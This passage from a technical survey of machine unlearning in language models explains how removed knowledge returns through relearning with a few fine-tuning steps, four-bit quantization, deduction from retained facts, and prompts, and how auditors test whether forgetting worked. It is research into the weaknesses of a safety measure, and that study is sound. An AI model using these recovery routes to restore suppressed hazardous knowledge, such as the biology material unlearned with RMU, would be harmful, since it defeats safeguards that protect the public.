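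Accuracy in the last row is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the models lost at most 1.3 points on a general knowledge exam. This is a large improvement on the results of 2024. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and minor component unlearning adds the rest. The result depends somewhat on how many directions the method leaves out. When it left out two instead of eight, accuracy on the biology questions rose to 36.7% after retraining. Longer training should also reverse more of the change, according to the formula that Xiao and colleagues derive, although they argue that corrections along minor directions tend to cancel out.

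Other resistant methods have clearer limits. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents JensUn, an unlearning method. After training on part of the forget set, the unlearned model regained little beyond that part, but a version with only 200 steps of unlearning went back up to 58% after training on harmless text. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds terms to NPO that are meant to make relearning difficult, and reports that they prevented recovery on WMDP biology. It compares this result with plain NPO, which is easy to reverse.

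A method's apparent resistance may also depend on how the tester trains the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some unlearning methods made relearning take more steps, but only when each step was small. A claim that a model withstands 500 steps therefore means little without the step size. TRIAGE also warns that some models resist retraining only because their general abilities have collapsed, as happened with tamper attack resistance in 2025.

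Glarou and Jaggi had more success by starting earlier. They inserted occasional steps of gradient ascent on medical text throughout pretraining and left most medical text out of the ordinary training data. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the control, but still only about 0.01% of its pretraining text. The token count also measures how slowly the model learns medicine, which Rosati and colleagues show is different from how little it knows.

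A company that keeps its model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model could also reapply the unlearning after every job. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) acknowledges that its method, K-FADE, does not resist full fine-tuning, but reports that applying the same change to the weights again afterwards restored most of the unlearning. This would not help with published weights, because whoever downloads them can skip the step.

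Abilities remain the hardest case. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove the programming language Perl from an eight-billion-weight model without damaging its Python or Bash. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems that the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, too abruptly for them to stop at a chosen point. In later runs of this kind, damage to Bash often came first. Changing a single layer was gentler, and all five runs met their limits on side effects. However, all five models then regained at least half of their lost performance after training on just eight examples. Eight short programs could hardly teach a model that much Perl from scratch, although knowing Python might help. Measuring how much it helps would require a control model that had never trained on Perl.

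## Rounding the weights brings removed knowledge back

Relearning takes some training, but many unlearned models start reproducing removed text after quantization, a routine step that involves no training. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser set of values that need only eight or four bits each. This shrinks a model with seven billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to 7 or 3.5, making it cheaper to run, and usually preserves most of its abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding to four bits undid most of the unlearning they tested.

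### How much came back

The researchers used the MUSE benchmark, which has two forget sets, one of BBC news articles and one of the Harry Potter novels. The original models had learned these texts by fine-tuning, and a retrained reference model had the same fine-tuning without the forget set. The researchers applied three versions each of gradient ascent and NPO: the method alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

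To test for memorized text, they prompted each model with the start of a passage and scored the overlap between its continuation and the real one, from 0 to 100. They scored answers to questions in a similar way. These are some of the results for the novels:

| Model | Overlap, full precision | Overlap, 8 bits | Overlap, 4 bits | Retain-set questions, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
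| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

Rounding to eight bits had little effect. Rounding to four bits brought back most of the memorized text in the last two rows, while the reference model's score hardly changed. Gradient ascent alone had already ruined the model, which is the only reason it seems to withstand rounding.

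The rounding in the table used no text, so any passages the models recited afterwards must already have been in the weights. This avoids the main difficulty of relearning tests, where the extra training may itself supply the answer. GPTQ and AWQ, two more elaborate methods that adjust their rounding using a sample of general text, gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

For the methods with a retain term, Zhang and colleagues report that the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before four-bit rounding and 83% after it. The 83% seems to be a share of what the original model knew after the same rounding. For example, a score of 75.6 is 89% of the rounded original's 85.3, but only 76% of the unrounded original's 99.8. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise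 from 13% to 54% for the news articles. These figures match the overlap scores divided by the unrounded original's score, so the two papers don't disagree.

Neither pair of percentages accounts for the reference model's score. On the news articles, the reference model, which never saw them, scores 20.8 and the original scores 58.4, so a model that "retains 13%" does worse than the reference. The clearest evidence of residual knowledge is therefore the gap after rounding, such as 75.6 against 13.6 on the novels.

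The effect also appeared with facts about famous people, which the model presumably knew from pretraining. The original model scored 85.9 on fill-in-the-blank questions. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 46.1, and rounding brought it back up to 64.6. After NPO, rounding raised the score only from 46.2 to 48.9.

### How an edit disappears in the rounding

The simplest method takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value, and sets the distance between allowed values, called the step, to

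$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. It then moves each weight to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With four bits, the step between rounded values is 0.8/8, or 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, both the old and the new value round to 0.3, and the edit is lost. With eight bits, the step is 0.8/128, or 0.00625. The old value now rounds to 0.3125 and the new one to 0.31875, so the edit survives. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, point out that if rounding erases the edits to a large share of the edited weights, the rounded unlearned model can behave much like the rounded original.

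The table supports this explanation. Once both models were rounded, the one that had undergone gradient ascent with the prediction penalty scored 51.3 on the retain-set questions, almost the same as the original's 50.5. Rounding had reversed both the unlearning and the damage it caused.

A simple calculation suggests that the loss of small edits does not fully explain why the knowledge returns. An edit smaller than the rounding step can survive if the weight is near a boundary. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight that moves from 0.348 to 0.354 goes from 0.3 to 0.4 after rounding. If weights fall evenly between the allowed values, an edit of 0.006 carries about 6% of them across a boundary, and each of those moves by 0.1. Rounding therefore erases about 94% of the edits and enlarges the rest, but the average movement is still 0.006. If the effects of the edits added up over billions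 of weights, much of the unlearning should survive.

Wang and colleagues' explanation would fill this gap. They argue that unlearning leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where forgetting depends on a precise combination of weights. In the example above, rounding shifts weights by up to 0.05, many times the size of the edit, which could easily disturb that combination. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions, its forgetting was disrupted much more than its performance on the retain set. Sharpness seemed to matter little for relearning in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but it may matter more for rounding. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error would be one way to compare the explanations. If the text came back as fully as it does after rounding, the loss of individual edits would explain little of the recovery.

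### Why the edits are so small

Developers keep unlearning edits small mainly to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, was 0.00001 in the MUSE experiments. Meta trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with a peak rate 30 times as high. The retain term also limits how far the weights move, since large changes would usually harm performance on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues therefore see a conflict between keeping a model useful and making its unlearning survive rounding.

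### Faint signals on a disk and in a model

On an overwritten hard disk, the old data remains as a faint signal, such as the difference between Gutmann's readings of 0.95 and 1.05, and an examiner needs a finer measurement to find it. Unlearning makes small changes to a model's full-precision weights, and rounding the weights removes those changes and restores something close to the old model. In both cases, whether the old information can be recovered depends on the size of the small differences relative to the precision of the measurement or rounding.

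The practical risk is greater for the model. Measuring a disk more finely takes a laboratory, while rounding a model takes ordinary software and may be done only to save memory. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) describes a regulator who checks a model at full precision although the company runs it at four bits. The removed text could then reappear in the chat window without any attack. Even a test equivalent to NIST's "clear" therefore has to use the rounded weights if the company runs those.

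Finer measurement can expose removed data in a model too, if someone has a copy from before the unlearning. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) explain in *WARP* that subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives roughly the correction that the forgotten example produced. They used this difference to help reconstruct the example in image classifiers. Gutmann's examiner would similarly subtract the expected signal from the measured one, but in a model both the old and new weights are known exactly.

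### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues tried applying a higher learning rate only to the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. In one case, this cut the overlap with the novels after rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the reference model's 13.6. But the score on retain-set questions fell from 51.3 to 35.5, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

Later methods lose less. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which allows a learning rate at least ten times higher, then merge the two sets before rounding. With one unlearning method, this raised the four-bit score on the retain-set questions about the novels from 50.2 to 58.1. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning, but only for the most sensitive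 weights, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, one of their models scored 33.0 on forget-set questions at four bits, compared with 50.9 without their method and 36.0 for the reference. On retain-set questions, it scored 38.9, still below the reference's 46.5. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method that remained effective at both eight and four bits, including on the WMDP questions, though four-bit rounding reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

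Khan and Sohel are more pessimistic and conclude that no method they tested could make a model forget well, keep at least 50% accuracy on the retain set, and still forget after four-bit rounding. The forgetting from their own method lasted through rounding, but accuracy on the retain set was only about 4.5%. An existing method called SalUn seems to be an exception in their results. Run with its published settings, it met the forgetting limits at every precision in one run out of three, and its accuracy on the retain set averaged 58%. The rounding test also has a problem, because it gives zero accuracy on the forget set at eight bits for every method, even where the model had forgotten little and still scored about 60% at both full precision and four bits. The test simulates the rounding of added weights, and Khan and Sohel did not see the four-bit recovery when they merged those weights into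 the model before rounding.

RMU failed one rounding test and passed another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, rounding the weights after RMU raised the overlap with the novels from 14.2 to 50.5, but it also raised the score on retain-set questions from 0 to 41.8. RMU had broken the model, and rounding partly repaired it. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding after RMU lowered the overlap from about 11 to 8. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, counts a rise after rounding as recovery of the target only if the score on a matched control set does not change by a similar amount. This rule identifies general repair, but even then the recovered passages must still have been in the weights.

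Passing a rounding test is also weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps to recover much of what RMU had suppressed, so an edit can be large enough to survive rounding and still be easy to reverse.

### Distance from the original weights

If small edits are easy to undo, the distance between the old and new weights might show how well unlearning has worked. The usual measure is the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

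$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i' - w_i)^2}.$$

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this idea on image classifiers small enough that they could also train a reference model. In one experiment, they tried to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier recognizes a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that picture. After unlearning, many models classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, much like the reference. The researchers then trained the models further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several methods, while the reference stayed near 50%.

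The models that resisted this recovery generally had weights further from the original model's. The researchers also checked whether accuracy dropped along a straight line between the old and new weights, a sign that the two models solve the task differently, but distance predicted resistance better. Two new methods designed to increase the distance resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set, and the other rewards distance directly. However, the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

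*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) offers some support from language models. It found that its method changed the weights much more than NPO did and also resisted relearning better. But the distance the weights moved may not cause the resistance. Random noise destroys information and also moves the weights, so the distance could be a side effect of the destruction.

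A large change to the weights is not enough by itself to ensure that the knowledge is gone. Training runs differ by chance, so a second model trained on data that include Susan's phone number might differ from the first as much as a model trained without the number would.

A network's weights can also move without changing what the network does. In many networks, a neuron passes on a positive input in proportion and blocks a negative one. Multiplying all its incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. Repeating this for thousands of neurons moves the weights very far from their original values but removes no knowledge. Maheri and colleagues use changes of this kind to make it harder to work out the forgotten data by comparing old and new weights. Rosati and colleagues used rescaling to slow down relearning, so a model altered in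 this way might even seem to confirm that moving the weights further makes relearning harder.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that it matters which weights change. A large distance can wrongly suggest resistance if the edits fall on weights that the retain set needs, while a small edit can be effective if it changes the weights that the forgotten material needs. In Rosati and colleagues' example, a model holds a secret only in the sign of one number. If that number is 0.001, setting it to zero erases the secret completely.

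## Deleted facts that can be worked out from what remains

Relearning and rounding bring back information that unlearning left in the weights. A removed fact can also be inferred from other facts that nobody tried to remove. Something similar happens on a disk, because drives store extra bits so that they can work out damaged ones.

### Redundancy on a disk

Suppose a drive stores the bits 1, 0 and 1, then adds a check bit of 0 so that the number of ones is even. If someone erases the second bit, the remaining three still contain an even number of ones, so the missing bit must be 0. An error-correcting code uses many check bits, each calculated from a different selection of the data. Gutmann describes a typical 1990s drive that added 11 bytes of check bits to every 512 bytes of data and could repair one damaged stretch of up to 22 bits, or two of up to 11 bits each. Gutmann therefore warned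 that a drive's error correction might restore data that someone had reliably erased.

The warning applies only to an erasure that leaves most of the sector unchanged. Whatever code the drive uses, the 11 check bytes can hold at most 11 bytes of information about the 512 data bytes, and the drive uses part of that to locate the damage. An ordinary overwrite replaces all 512 data bytes, and the drive calculates new check bytes to match. Engineers designed this redundancy, so they know where it is and how much it can restore.

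Redundancy arises in a neural network without anyone designing it, because the facts in the training text depend on one another. No one can say in advance how much deleted information this redundancy could restore or which weights hold it.

### Forgetting one family relationship

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the example of a model that knows three facts about a family. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. A developer makes the model forget the first fact. Anyone who gets the other two out of the model can deduce it again, using the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's. (In real families this rule sometimes fails, for instance when the husband has a child from an earlier marriage.)

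Let $K$ be the facts that the model knows, $R$ the rules that connect them, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from the facts by the rules. If the model forgets a set of facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R),$$

that is, when the target no longer follows from what is left. The model does not have to forget the whole family for this. Forgetting the target and Wyatt's father is enough, and so is forgetting the target and Camila's husband. Wu and colleagues call such a set minimal if leaving out any of its facts would make the deduction possible again. They measure recall, which is the largest share of any minimal set $U^*$ that the model has forgotten:

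$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. For the three-fact family, the measures work out as follows:

| Facts forgotten | Child still deducible | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| The child and Wyatt's father | No | 1 | 1 |
| All three | No | 1 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birth years. They fine-tuned four language models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove just the target relationship with little damage to other facts. Deep unlearning was much harder, because it could require the model to forget more than ten facts. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both accuracy and recall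 with any model. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama 2, which means the model lost about 160 of its 700 facts in forgetting one relationship. Most of the damage was to other family relationships. A revised version of the paper reports similar difficulty with real-world facts.

Even a recall of 0.8 would have been too low. If the model had forgotten enough to block every deduction of the target fact, the forgotten facts would include a complete minimal set and recall would be 1. A lower recall means that the target can still be deduced, provided the calculation covers all the minimal sets. Wu and colleagues could generate only some of them, so their figures may slightly understate recall.

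They also ran the methods without a retain term. Including one might have limited the damage, but if the retain set had included Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, the term would have protected the facts that identify the child. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark that also uses chains of facts, reports that its unlearning method lowered accuracy on the facts most closely entangled with the target, even though the method tries to protect neighboring facts.

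### Inferences that are only probable

Many real inferences are less certain than the family example. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that no longer retains the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts are strong evidence that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but not proof, because meteorites also form craters. To find such evidence, the researchers take possible related facts from a public database such as Wikidata, ask the unlearned model whether each is true, and keep those it affirms with enough confidence. A more powerful language model then judges how strongly these facts support the removed one.

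They found that the usual tests overestimate how well unlearning works, and that even related facts held with low confidence could undermine it. However, the judge probably already encodes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so it may overrate the evidence. The researchers calibrated the judge against human experts, but experts who know the answer may have the same bias. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) offers some support for the finding from a different kind of test. With five unlearning methods, removed facts were often easier to recover through questions that chain several facts together than through simple questions.

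*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a target's "forget-closure", which includes every statement and paraphrase of the target, along with the intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to it. For a mathematical theorem, it is hard to see where this would stop, because the theorem follows from the axioms, and a model without the axioms would also lack much of the rest of mathematics. Deep unlearning removes less because it only has to break each chain at one link, but it still requires finding all the chains.

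### Facts that no document states

In the family example, a person can extract the remaining facts and do the reasoning. A model can also make an inference during training and learn a fact that no training document contained. Treutlein and colleagues showed this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no document named it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away. Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a place on the globe, so the documents together identified Paris even though no single one did.

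The researchers ran five experiments of this type. The results below are for GPT-3.5, which had to answer without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning.

| Hidden fact | What a typical document showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which city a code name stands for | One distance or direction | Named the city correctly 56% of the time |
| The formula of a function | One input and its output | Gave most simple formulas but struggled with more complex ones |
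| How biased a coin is | One flip | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models gave usable signs of whether the bias was 70% or 80% |
| The values of several hidden bits | Whether the sum of some of them was odd or even | Put 80% probability on the right values |
| Which two unnamed functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs of one function | Poor, but better than guessing |

Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than when they fine-tuned it on them. This suggests that the models made the inferences during fine-tuning, rather than from documents they recalled when questioned.

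These experiments made the task easier than usual, because the training data contained little except clues. Ordinary text has fewer clues and far more irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because that would require much more complex inferences.

Later models are much better at a related skill, combining known facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was close to chance on four steps. So if an unlearned model answers "Wyatt" when asked about Camila's child, a tester can't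 tell from the answer alone whether the fact survived or the model deduced it from other facts.

Tests with invented facts may underestimate a model's ability to work out deleted facts from what remains. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts learned by fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. A model might therefore deduce facts about a real family more easily than about the invented Flores and Ross families.

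### Indirect evidence in ordinary text

Indirect evidence also matters for grammar in ordinary training text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models on Wikipedia and studied 15 features of English grammar. One is the rule that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and the same sentence with "herself" incorrect. For each feature, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly showed it. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence pushes a model toward a given answer, to pick the 60,000 most helpful sentences (about 2.5% of the text) from the rest.

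For all 15 features, retraining from scratch without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without 60,000 similar but randomly chosen ones, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The largest drops were generally on features that the models had never learned well. For the five features with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct ones. A developer who put only the direct examples in the forget set would therefore miss much of the data from which a model learns the rule.

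The study also gives some reason for optimism. Researchers can find part of the indirect evidence, and this evidence is fairly specific, since removing the sentences that supported one feature lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. It is not yet known whether the same search would work for facts, or in models a thousand times larger.

A model can pick up attitudes from indirect evidence as well. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model then took left-wing or right-wing positions on subjects far from economics. Training on answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. A developer who later tried to remove the slant by searching the training data for political opinions would probably miss the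 answers about music. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) compares the hidden-city result with experiments in which models could infer the behavior they were being trained to adopt.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A user can also restore removed knowledge through the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model keeps the definition of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user only has to write that a tiger is a big, striped cat for the model to reason about tigers again. This works because of in-context learning, the ability of language models to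 use new definitions and instructions given in the prompt.

Neither retraining without any text about tigers nor filtering such text out before the first training run would prevent this, because the resulting model could read the same definition. Shumailov and colleagues argue that no unlearning method can do better than never training on the material. They conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a particular use must also filter prompts and answers. They concede that filters have limits too, since whether a request is harmful may depend on its context. Filters also do not protect published weights.

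For abilities, unlearning may sometimes do better than never having trained on the material. RMU, for example, disrupts the model's activations on any text about the unwanted subject, which might include a definition in the prompt. But the user could describe the subject under another name, and relearning tests have shown that brief training can largely undo RMU.

*UnUnlearning* makes an argument without experiments, and how much that argument matters depends on what the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one line. Susan's phone number is the opposite case, because anyone who can type it into the prompt already has it, and the paper explicitly leaves privacy aside. Hazardous abilities fall in between. Unlearning achieves something if it removes a few details that are hard to find elsewhere, since the user still has to find them, but very little if it removes only a concept that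 anyone can rebuild from school chemistry.

### When a deduced fact counts as residual knowledge

An erasure does not fail because the owner later copies the file back onto the disk. Inference and prompting can be judged similarly, by comparison with the retrained reference model. That model might still work out where Carlos will be on Thursday, and it could deduce Camila's child from the other two facts, infer Paris from the distances or use a definition of a tiger given in the prompt. An unlearned model that does no more than this has no residual knowledge. The unlearning has succeeded if the aim was to remove a record, but failed if the aim was to stop anyone from getting the fact or using the ability.

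No unlearning algorithm can meet both of these standards when the retain set implies the target, because any model that matches the reference can then deduce the target.

The developer can resolve the disagreement by enlarging the forget set, for example by adding the sentence that names Wyatt's father. A reference model trained without that sentence can't make the deduction either, so the standards agree again. But the sentence is also about Wyatt and Xavier, who never asked for its removal. Forgetting who Camila's husband is would block the deduction equally well, so the developer needs some other reason to choose which fact to remove.

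The choice of standard also affects how to read a test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that some tests may reteach the model what it had forgotten. Answers obtained this way don't show that a record survived. They are still relevant for a dangerous ability, because an attacker could supply the same information. The tester should report how much help the model needed.

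## Checking whether a model has forgotten

An auditor can check an overwritten disk against a known pattern, such as zeros, but no one knows in advance what weights a network should have after unlearning. The auditor has to compare the model with others that never trained on the forget set, or look for signs of that set in the model's answers and activations. These methods can expose leftover knowledge, but showing that none remains is much harder.

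### A guarantee in terms of probabilities

The usual formal standard for unlearning is called $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ the retrained reference model. Both are random, because training and unlearning involve chance. In the definition that Hsu and colleagues use, the following must hold for every set $T$ of possible models:

$$\Pr[U \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in T] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in T] + \delta.$$

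The set $T$ can be all models with a given property, such as giving Susan's correct area code. If 20% of retrained models would infer the code from her address, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, at most about 22.1% of unlearned models may give it. If no retrained model would output her full number, an unlearned model may do so with a probability of at most $\delta$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining.

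The definition covers every test that starts from the finished model, including relearning tests and tests that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a tester receives a model that is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and has to say which it is. If $\delta$ is negligible, even the best possible tester is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Suppose a tester is given either an unlearned model or one retrained without the data, with equal probability, and must say which it is. The unlearning guarantee limits the tester's accuracy to 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.3% for $\varepsilon = 5$, so a guarantee with a large $\varepsilon$ gives very little assurance. If a tester is right 90% of the time, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.2. Tests can therefore refute a claimed guarantee, but proving one requires a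 mathematical argument about the unlearning procedure.

Even under a perfect guarantee, the unlearned model can infer whatever the retrained one could, such as the name of Camila's child. The guarantee also covers only the finished model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts removed data after exact retraining if the attacker can query both the old and new models. This is a realistic concern for published weights, because the developer can't recall the old version.

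Proofs of the guarantee mostly cover simple models. Hsu and colleagues credit Guo and others with one of the first, in 2020, for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input to reach a decision. With a suitable loss function, such a classifier has a single best set of weights, and there is a provable limit on how far those weights move when one record is removed from the data. One corrective step covers most of that distance, and random noise hides the rest. Later proofs cover training with added noise, but they also assume either a unique solution or that training settles into a unique distribution of solutions. These assumptions tend to fail for deep networks, whose loss usually has many low points. A 2023 survey, also titled *Machine Unlearning*, concludes that methods with theoretical guarantees can rarely be applied to complex models.

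### Membership inference without a reference model

Without a proof, an auditor can try membership inference, which resembles recognizing a known file on a disk. The simplest version uses the model's confidence, since models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on.

Such a test can be misleading without a reference model. Hsu and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell training pictures from new ones by a network's output, then applied it to the forget set. On CIFAR-10, it labeled over 99.9% of the forget set as training pictures for the original network, and 77.5% for a network retrained without those pictures. An auditor who had only an unlearned model with a score of 77.5% might think unlearning had failed badly, although the model would match retraining on this test.

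Other checks can contradict the membership test. After gradient ascent, the network misclassified 61% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 9% for the retrained network, which suggests that it had forgotten too much. Yet the membership test labeled all the forgotten pictures as training pictures. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such checks, cites similar cases in which a model passes one test and fails another.

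The people whose data are in a model rarely have a reference model retrained without those data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that without one, these people can't interpret accuracy, relearning time or membership inference results. A company that had retrained its model could release the new version, so the reference tends to be missing when people need it.

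Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, cite evidence that membership inference often does little better than guessing on language models. But Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, detected unlearned texts with very high confidence using a stricter test. When a membership test fails to detect a text, the test may therefore just be too weak. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, add that an attacker may be able to infer what a developer removed even when no question retrieves it.

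### Forgotten pictures with small changes

A model may treat a forgotten picture exactly as the retrained model does and still recognize near copies of it too well. Hsu and colleagues measure this by making small random changes to a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, and calculating the ratio

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}.$$

Here $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained one, and $x'$ is a randomly altered copy within a distance $\tau$ of the original. Hsu and colleagues made 100 copies of each picture and averaged the ratio over the forget set. If the unlearned model correctly classifies 90 altered copies of an airplane picture and the retrained model correctly classifies 75, the ratio is 1.2.

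A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still benefits from having trained on the picture. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves a payment system that recognizes faces or palms. Someone might be able to craft an altered image that the system still accepts as that customer. The researchers consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable, because the model has lost some ability to recognize the forgotten pictures, but an observer might still detect the difference.

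They also state that the ratio can equal 1 only if the two models are identical. This is too strong, because two models could recognize different copies equally often. An average of 1 over the whole forget set is even weaker evidence that they are identical, since a ratio of 1.3 for one picture can cancel 0.7 for another.

Hsu and colleagues prove that some disagreement between the two models is "inevitable", even under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. The proof treats each picture as a point on a sphere of radius 1 with $d$ dimensions, and assumes that the models agree on at most half of the sphere. They then disagree on at least the other half. In many dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere is very close to any region that large, so almost any picture has a near neighbor that the models classify differently. The proof puts the probability of disagreement, at the picture itself or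 within a distance $\tau$, at no less than about

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}\left(1 - c\,e^{-2\varepsilon-(d-1)\tau^2/2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so for $\tau = 0.1$ the exponential term is less than one in a million and the bracket is practically 1. But for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the first factor is only about 3 in 100,000. "Inevitable" therefore means that the guaranteed probability is above zero, and it may be tiny. The assumption about half the sphere is also hard to check. Good classifiers agree on most photographs, but photographs make up very little of the sphere, and nearly all its other points would look like noise.

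The experiments are better evidence that the effect matters. Hsu and colleagues removed half the pictures of one class from three collections. On CIFAR-10, further training on the retain set alone left the ratio nearly as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent lowered the ratio below 1 even for unaltered pictures. On a small collection with five classes, a method called NTK nearly matched the retrained model's accuracy, but its ratio stayed above 1, so the usual accuracy measures would not have revealed the problem. Hsu and colleagues' own method, RURK, trains the network to stop recognizing altered copies of the forget set. RURK kept the ratio near 1 for changes smaller than 0.01 and reduced it for larger ones.

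The results on the largest collection, ImageNet-100, are harder to interpret. The retrained model classified 68% of the test pictures correctly, while the unlearned models classified 72% to 75% correctly. A better classifier should recognize more altered pictures of every kind, including ones that neither model trained on, so part of any ratio above 1 may reflect better overall training. Calculating the same ratio for new pictures of the same class would show how large that part is.

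### What the activations reveal

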